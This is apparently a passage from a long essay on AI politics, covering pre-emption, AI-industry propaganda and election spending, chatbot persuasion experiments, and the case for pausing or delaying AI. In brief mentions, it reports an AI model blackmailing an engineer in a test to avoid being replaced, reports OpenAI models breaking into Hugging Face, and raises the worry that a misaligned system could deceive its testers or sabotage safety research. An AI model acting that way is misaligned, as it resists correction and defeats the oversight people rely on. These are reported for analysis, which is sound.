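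Pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws, has divided Republicans from one another at least as much as from Democrats. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried again to pass pre-emption later that year and failed, after which Trump signed an executive order telling his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Toscano and Stone (2026) recount this history in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group that opposes pre-emption. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

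AI companies want to avoid fifty different sets of state rules, which is a reasonable concern even for a company that would accept strict ones. Many conservatives want states to keep their powers, especially the power to protect children. Supporters of overriding state laws also argue that slow, inconsistent regulation would help China. None of these motives is unique to one party. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that again focused on overriding state laws, with some federal protection for children. If Congress enacted it without adding strong safety duties, states could no longer fill the gap, and preparation for strong AI would suffer whether or not party conflict was the cause.

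### Whether politics harms preparation

Amodei thinks the people who raised the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024 did much to make it a partisan issue. In his account, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He writes that a backlash was bound to follow and that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". By 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although the danger was closer. Amodei therefore recommends sober language and limited rules until there is stronger evidence for more.

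He names no culprits, but Eliezer Yudkowsky made a proposal that fits his description. In Time magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke it. Such a proposal could make more modest ones look suspect.

But Amodei's explanation fits the events only partly. Republicans attacked Biden's order for its supposed left-wing ideas and its burden on innovation, and Lutnick complained of censorship. These complaints resemble the older quarrels about race and big government that divided legislators in Colorado, and have little to do with predictions of extinction. Amodei also offers a rival explanation in the same essay, that AI can earn trillions of dollars a year and so much money makes even simple restraints hard to impose. Legislators would have faced this pressure even if every warning had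 been calm. Voters also disagree least about safety, though they should disagree most about it if alarm had polarised the public.

Others think laws on neglected issues usually come about through political conflict. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that well-organised interests do best when a dispute stays private, and that the weaker side gains by drawing in the public. The Clean Air Act of 1970 supports his argument. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who expected to run against each other, competed to be tougher on pollution, and the Senate passed the act unanimously. Pollution was by then a political issue, but it had not yet divided the parties.

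Keeping an issue out of party politics can also produce weak laws. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on AI may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it hoping it will be the last. Idaho's legislators voted unanimously only after they had dropped the requirement to show that the software was fair. A law on strong AI that won similar support might require companies to publish their safety plans without requiring the plans to be good.

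Delay could also produce worse laws. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, although it hardly mattered in 2024. He argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* that public anger will build as long as politicians put off serious rules, until a crisis forces them to act in haste. The resulting law might protect people poorly and still greatly harm American industry.

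Voters might reward politicians who act sooner. Toscano and Stone asked almost 6,200 Americans how a candidate's position would affect their vote, choosing the candidate's party and position at random for each respondent. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported pre-emption, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed them. What people say in a survey is weak evidence of how they will vote, and protecting children is an easier cause than protecting people from AI that does not exist yet. Still, the experiment suggests that a Republican politician can support some AI regulation without losing Republican voters.

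Political competition has probably helped preparation more than it has hurt it so far, because it has made politicians pay attention to a danger that most of them ignored. Polarisation, however, ended the reporting duties in Biden's order and makes anything one party achieves an obvious target for the next. It could soon do more damage, because a safety law needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house of Congress. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Republican voters who like a bill in a neutral poll might turn against it if the president called it a Democratic plot.

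## Propaganda about AI and propaganda made with AI

In 2025 and 2026, AI investors, AI companies, their critics and operators in China all used propaganda, some of it true, to influence American opinion on AI. Meanwhile, researchers found that chatbots can shift people's political views in a single short conversation.

### How to manufacture doubt

In December 1953 the heads of America's largest tobacco companies met in New York to discuss new evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. They only had to persuade smokers and legislators that scientists were undecided, not prove that cigarettes were safe. The next month the companies questioned the evidence and promised money for research in an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo summing up the method.

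The method exploits the fact that science never removes all doubt. A company pays for research into other possible causes of the harm, publicises the few experts who sincerely disagree, and asks governments to wait until the science is settled. Each statement may be accurate, but the suggestion that nobody should act before every expert agrees is misleading. Oil companies later took the same approach to climate change. Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain it was.

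In 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, warned that companies could do this with superintelligence. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter*, he found only small hints of it at the time but saw potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect.

The tobacco industry's method of spreading doubt would work well for AI. Most experts on the dangers of smoking worked outside the industry, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would have to obey any rules on it. Many computer scientists also doubt that superintelligence is near, partly because researchers in their field have made grand predictions before and been wrong, so a company would not need to invent critics. No experiment can settle the question until superintelligence exists. Some AI companies also own the search engines and social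 networks where people would look for an answer.

Baum distinguished scepticism that aims at understanding from scepticism that aims at a political result. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, publish their reasons and have named developments that would undermine their view, so it would be unfair to treat them as hired doubters. Doing so would also let people who cannot answer their arguments avoid them.

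So far the AI industry's campaigns have differed from tobacco's. Altman and Amodei have both warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so the industry can hardly claim that nobody in it is worried. Its allies mostly argue instead that regulation would be worse than the danger, above all because it would help China.

### Who pays for the messages

Much of the money goes through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they give nothing directly to candidates. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) identifies the backers of the largest groups.

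| Groups | Main backers | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and some Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI money a liability for any politician who takes it |

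Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic forbade the nonprofit to spend the money on elections, though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

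By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the elections. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of that, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Another tracker, which Stan cites, puts the total at $79 million.

Some sponsors pay people to pass on a message as if it were their own. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation, traced at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to a marketing company called Urban Legend. More than 80 influencers on the social network X shared the campaigns' links, and most of their posts did not mention payment. The most common messages attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on China and AI chips, including sales by the chipmaker Nvidia. Only three of the promoted articles argued for caution about AI.

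The evidence that the posts were paid for is circumstantial. Their links passed through a web address that Urban Legend apparently uses to count clicks, which suggests that Urban Legend organised the posts but does not indicate who paid for them. One post did name a sponsor, Build American AI, a nonprofit connected to Leading the Future. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is not neutral either, since it is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

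In May, Wired magazine reported on Build American AI, describing a campaign to promote AI and stir up fear of China. A month later, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold the story as evidence that Americans were exaggerating the Chinese threat. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, which used Wired's report on American propaganda as propaganda of its own, apparently without inventing much.

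### Whether the warnings exaggerate

People who warn about AI sometimes exaggerate too. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. The engineer and the affair that the model threatened to reveal were fictional, and the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The test was useful evidence of what a model might do, but many retellings left out these details and made it sound like a real incident.

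In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that some people had worried about rogue AI for so long that they took the sudden progress of recent years as proof that they were right. He describes "an evangelical conviction" among them and a habit of answering awkward questions with dismissal or anger. He is criticizing how they argue, and they could still be right. Even Erdil, who expects a longer wait than most forecasters do, does not rule out runaway progress in the next few years.

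Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think plain alarm is warranted. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares replies to allies who would rather talk about job losses or terrorists with chatbots. He argues that listeners notice when speakers promote a cause they privately consider secondary, and then trust those speakers less. Rules against terrorists or fake videos would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and there may not be time to lead the public gently from small worries to large ones. Politicians also often take blunt warnings about extinction better than expected. At one dinner where guests brought up terrorism, an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe people out, which he said companies might build within three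 years.

The argument from honesty is good, but it also applies to how much certainty a writer expresses. Soares writes that if companies build superintelligence, "everyone dies", without a "probably". Many experts who fear extinction consider it possible rather than certain, and a listener who discovers this may trust the rest of the message less. Soares sincerely believes the claim, so he is not deceiving anyone, but that does not make it well supported. Politicians who agree to dinner with people worried about AI are also likely to be more sympathetic than average.

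Engagious, a research firm, tested how ordinary Americans react to such messages using dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these quotes with the story of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Disasters that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

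The August script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to Hugging Face and finally to catastrophe. This is close to the gradual approach that Soares rejects, although it ended with the danger he cares about. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed rules, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for some protection against the worst danger without convincing people of it.

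These results are only suggestive. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the work, and a few focus groups can't represent a country. The firm also changed more than one thing between rounds. For example, the August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" where the July script said AI makes people dumber. The Hugging Face story probably helped, but the tests can't show how much. Participants disbelieved many claims in a rival, optimistic script, but a company with a large advertising budget might have written a better one.

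### What the midterms showed

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first general election with large-scale political spending over AI, but the most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City that June. Leading the Future, a group allied with the AI industry, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

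After that they became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts this as the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts three, all of which it lost.

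On the other side, the Democrats backed by Public First won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had 11 targets between them, but only ten people, because both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. All ten were defeated, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

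Win rates are a poor measure because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. The money was often not enough to win a competitive race, though some candidates might have lost by more without it.

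Analysts disagree about how much AI influenced voters. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) emphasises anger over data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. That figure is probably too high, since people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it.

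Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because they were only about data centres. The industry lost 40 of 41. Its opponents also used propaganda. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, cites an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

The consequences for legislation could be large. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House who has sponsored an AI bill with a Republican colleague, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails on AI and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to provide them. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

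On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that stop a minority from blocking a bill. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, assuming that every Democrat voted with them. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) doubt that Democrats will stay united, because many different kinds of Democrat won and they agree on little about AI.

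The industry's campaign may have helped its opponents by giving them a rich and unpopular enemy. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to spend on the 2028 elections.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In December 2025, *Science* published three experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues on how much difference this makes. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared their views with those of a control group on a scale from 0 to 100.

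Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views about 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point on average, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more, raising the effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructing the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence raised it by 27 percent.

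The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who had started out opposed by 26. It was also less accurate. A typical conversation contained 5.6 factual claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. A conversation with the most persuasive combination contained 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The models persuaded people by giving them many specific claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong, so this does not mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths.

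Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar results in *Nature* the same week, from experiments on real elections. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier studies. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters 1.5 points. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland, which held elections in 2025, shifted by about 10 points. Models were much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

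Participants in both studies had agreed to talk about politics with a machine. Few voters would seek out a campaign's chatbot, which limits what a campaign could achieve with one. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the change was clumsy. They might not notice if a chatbot's answers about AI regulation slightly favoured the company that made it.

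### Covert campaigns about AI policy

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) documents two operations that used AI and targeted AI policy. The company banned the ChatGPT accounts behind them, which probably originated in China.

OpenAI named one operation "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators seem to have worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese to write comments in English. Posing as Americans, they blamed data centres for high electricity prices and attached links to genuine news stories. The other operation criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Trump but not Xi. A connected network of accounts also falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

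Neither operation seems to have achieved much. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because it depends on data centres and was itself a target, and outsiders cannot inspect the ChatGPT accounts. But if OpenAI had wanted to discredit opponents of data centres, it would have had reason to exaggerate the operation's success rather than give it the lowest rating.

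Others were less careful. When the report appeared, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, predicted that it would fuel Republicans' and AI supporters' claims of foreign meddling. In August Bolt (2026), in *The CCP Is Fueling America's War on AI Data Centers*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, said in the headline that the Chinese campaign was working. The accusation could do more damage than the operation, because people who oppose a data centre over their electricity bills have a real complaint, and officials can ignore it more easily if they believe it came from Beijing.

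### From propaganda to poorer preparation

Most political persuasion has small effects, which is a serious objection to worrying about either kind of propaganda. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in American general elections is zero. That fits both the midterm results and the evidence that adults seldom change their minds permanently. In 2025 Kalla and other colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by ordinary methods, but that ordinary methods were still much easier to use on a large scale.

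The objection is strongest for elections between a Republican and a Democrat, where most voters already know which party they support. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion could work in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels. Rules for frontier developers resemble those cases, because few people have firm views on how a government should test an AI model.

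A sponsor also may not need to persuade the public. Public support for safety standards is already very broad, but legislators decide what the standards contain, and there are far fewer of them to persuade. The eight largest technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025 (Urwin, 2026, *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America’s Next Political Fault Line*). Only part of that lobbying concerned AI, but the total is more than two and a half times what the industry's super PACs spent on the midterms.

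Propaganda can weaken preparation even if it changes nobody's party or values. Confusion about facts can lead legislators to write rules for the wrong danger. Distrust of experts makes it harder to learn which danger is the right one, and it also leads people to discount warnings that are true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent tester would raise the alarm about 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the tester raises the alarm, the official should now put the chance of danger at

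(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent.

Now suppose that a campaign has convinced the official that such testers are "doomers" who would raise the alarm about 60 percent of safe models. After the same warning, the official puts the chance of danger at only

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 percent.

The tester is as reliable as before, but an official who would have stopped the release at 50 percent may well allow it at 14 percent. The lower figure would be right if testers really did raise so many false alarms, so people who exaggerate the danger of AI can help their opponents discredit warnings.

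Tobacco companies had to sustain doubt about the dangers of smoking for a long time. The first federal warning labels appeared on American cigarette packets in 1966, twelve years after the newspaper advertisement, and smoking kept killing people for decades afterwards. If strong AI arrives in 2028, a campaign against safety rules would have to delay them for only about two years.

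## Whether delaying AI would help

If people are not ready for strong AI, they could try to postpone it. The last premise of the pessimistic argument is that neither delay nor help from AI will make humanity responsible enough in time. How much delay would help depends on how long it lasts and what changes during it.

### What delay would buy

Even a few months' delay could help safety researchers. AI companies hope that AI will soon do most safety research, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that this would help a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* he points out that the work would still take time. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, people have to make sure at every stage that the next one will not destroy them.

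Laws, treaties and testing agencies take years to set up, while a long reflection on humanity's values could last for generations. People could do this reflecting after they build strong AI, provided they put off irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Those who think building strong AI is itself irreversible would rather reflect first.

### Proposals to pause or stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. The companies were supposed to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would check. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

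The Future of Life Institute's next proposal set no end date. Its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the first 50,000 signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The institute went on to collect more than 71,000 signatures. In the organisers' own poll, which Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 percent of respondents agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

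A ban that lasts until people are ready answers the pessimistic argument better than a six-month ban. But someone would have to judge when scientists agree and the public consents, and the one-sentence statement does not specify who. Experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so they may never agree that it is safe, in which case the ban would be permanent.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, sets out a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once highly autonomous, broadly general and at least as intelligent as the best people. Companies would have to account for the computing power they use. Laws and security features built into AI chips would then cap the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it, so that no system could become too powerful or work too fast. Anyone who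 built a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had not been negligent. Companies could still sell "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties, such as a program that designs drugs but pursues no goals of its own.

Aguirre would consider allowing AGI later, once people had the science and institutions to build it safely. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same work, lists disruptions to jobs, public debate and the balance of power, and concludes that humanity might adapt to them, "but only with much more time".

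The plan relies on only a handful of companies making the specialised chips. Its cap on the compute used to run models also fills a gap in laws that cover only training compute. But a fixed cap would become less effective as AI becomes more efficient, just as legal compute thresholds do. Even if a dangerous system at first needed 1,000 times the compute that the cap allows, the cap would work for only about 20 months to six years, based on current estimates of the rate of efficiency gains.

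### When waiting helps

Nobody can really measure responsibility in points, but pretending to makes the logic of delay clearer. Suppose humanity is *G* points short of what it needs. Each year of delay adds *v* points of responsibility, while the growing danger raises the requirement by *w* points. After *d* years, the shortfall is

*G* − (*v* − *w*) × *d*.

If humanity is 12 points short of the responsibility it needs to handle strong AI and gains 2 points a year, a six-year delay would close the gap, provided the requirement stays constant. If the requirement rises by 1 point a year, the delay would have to be twelve years, and at 1.8 points a year it would have to be sixty. If the requirement rises by 3 points a year, the shortfall would grow from 12 points to 22 over a ten-year delay.

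The danger can grow during a delay because chips get cheaper, researchers publish better methods, and more groups become able to build what only a few could before. Humanity may not become more responsible in that time, since legislators who no longer expect strong AI next year may turn to other issues.

The table compares three delays with the speed of past change. The figures for the public assume that opinion changes only as younger generations replace older ones, and those for AI companies assume that a fifth of the staff leaves each year.

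| Delay | Laws and treaties | Rise in public support for a norm | Share of an AI company's staff replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Enough to amend an existing law, as the EU did in eight months | 0.7 points | 20% |
| 10 years | Enough to pass and enforce a law like the EU's AI Act, but not to repeat the response to CFCs | 7 points | About 90% |
| 30 years | Enough for the first binding rules on CFCs or nuclear tests, but not on greenhouse gases | 21 points | Nearly all |

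A one-year delay would mainly help people who already have plans for the time, such as safety researchers with tests to run. Over ten years, new institutions and a different professional culture could develop. The public's morals would need about thirty years to change much, unless adults changed their minds unusually fast.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In 2014, Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, but he has since drawn attention to the harm that waiting could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what launch date would be best for people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

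The simplest version of the model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody, it increases life expectancy when

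(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and let safety work reduce it at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

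*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of the results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
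| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only if the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly.

Rearranging the formula gives the risk people would accept at launch, (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, they should launch once the chance that the AI kills everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. If it cuts the risk by half each year, they should wait until the chance has fallen to about 3 percent.

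Some of the results change a lot with the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero. If people also discount future years of life by 3 percent annually, the best wait becomes 29 years. It drops back to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to 4.4 years if each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before.

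Bostrom's assumed death rate also favours an early launch. He turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.75 percent of the world's population, because most people are far from old age. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using a death rate of 1 percent, which allows for some ageing during the wait, raises the best delay from eight months to more than eight years.

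Bostrom argues that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before releasing it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could study the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, about another year of fairly fast progress, and then much less. In most versions of the model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

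This timing makes sense if the finished system stays harmless while people study it. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI companies are not on track to align even an automated researcher, a misaligned system could deceive the people testing it or sabotage the safety work it was meant to help with. A company would also have to pause just when its product had become most valuable.

### Whose lives count

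Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects strongly that this leaves out the future generations he and many others care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

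In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that, all things considered, he would not endorse the focus on existing people. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that studying one part at a time is useful. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means the 97 percent figure is not a recommendation.

Counting humanity's future makes the acceptable risk much lower. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble, but selfish people who mainly want to survive should accept more.

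The usual case for delay also assumes that a civilisation built by AI would be worth far less than a human one, though supporters of delay seldom say so. They argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth years of waiting. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would clearly destroy that value. But if AI killed or displaced people, it might go on to build a civilisation of its own, and the loss would then be nearly total only if that civilisation had comparatively little value.

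There are good reasons to think a future in which AI replaces humanity might be worth less than a human one. AI systems may have no experiences, or may pursue goals that nobody would find valuable. People may also care about humanity's survival for its own sake. And the deaths of eight billion people would be a catastrophe whatever came afterwards. But supporters of delay need to give these reasons, and some of them are uncertain.

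Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing extreme suffering, argues in *Thoughts on AI pause* that a future under human control could also contain terrible suffering. Vinding cites the researcher Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52 percent chance that human control of AI would lead to less suffering than its absence, and thinks it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall. Someone who shares Bar's concern for animals could find this persuasive, but it is also an argument for using a delay to improve human values.

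### What could get worse

A pause could backfire even among people who agree on values, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse the next one. An exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where there is less public oversight. A long pause could cause a recession in which people fight over a fixed stock of wealth, which would be especially harmful if Powell and Buchanan are right that people care less about outsiders when they feel threatened.

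A badly designed pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI abilities. If governments stopped large training runs for ten years but the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, reaching that ability would take about 59,000 times less compute when the pause ended. This is an extreme case, because progress in methods would probably slow without large experiments. But it suggests that a long pause would have to cover some research as well as training.

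The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that people's values could deteriorate during a long reflection, in which humanity knows how to build strong AI but holds back in order to think. Dai imagines the rise of a movement like China's Cultural Revolution, in which young radicals persecuted teachers and officials in the name of ideological purity. The movement's leaders might then decide to build the AI. China abandoned the Cultural Revolution's policies within a few years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976. Dai doubts that people could count on such a recovery again, because new technologies might help fanatics stay in power.

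The danger increases with the length of the reflection. If the chance of such an upheaval in a country able to build strong AI were 0.5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent over 30 years and 63 percent over 200. Dai still thought the long reflection might be worth pursuing, because more direct routes to safe AI looked so unpromising.

### The valley of bad civilizational adequacy

A society that becomes generally wiser and better run could handle AI worse at first. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, sets out this possibility. "Civilizational adequacy" means, roughly, a society's ability to adopt sensible policies. The post's examples are admitting more skilled immigrants, building cheaper and denser housing near San Francisco, and producing plenty of cheap energy. All of these would make people richer, but they would also bring AI researchers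 together and make their experiments cheaper. The "valley" is the period of greater danger that a society would go through if it improved in these ways before it learned restraint.

Suppose strong AI is 10 years away and people need 15 years to get ready. If better government brings readiness forward by one year and strong AI forward by three, the gap grows from five years to seven.

The post also gives several counterarguments. Housing reform may be too slow to matter if strong AI comes soon, and economic stagnation is also dangerous. A society that can get growth right may also be able to get AI right, and some of the skilled immigrants would work on safety. So the valley is possible but not certain. If the forecasts of late 2026 are right, housing policy would have little time to matter, but cheap electricity and quick permits for data centres could speed up AI within a few years. Americans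 who block a data centre because of their electricity bills may be delaying strong AI unintentionally, but this does not make anyone readier for it.

### Whether a useful delay is feasible

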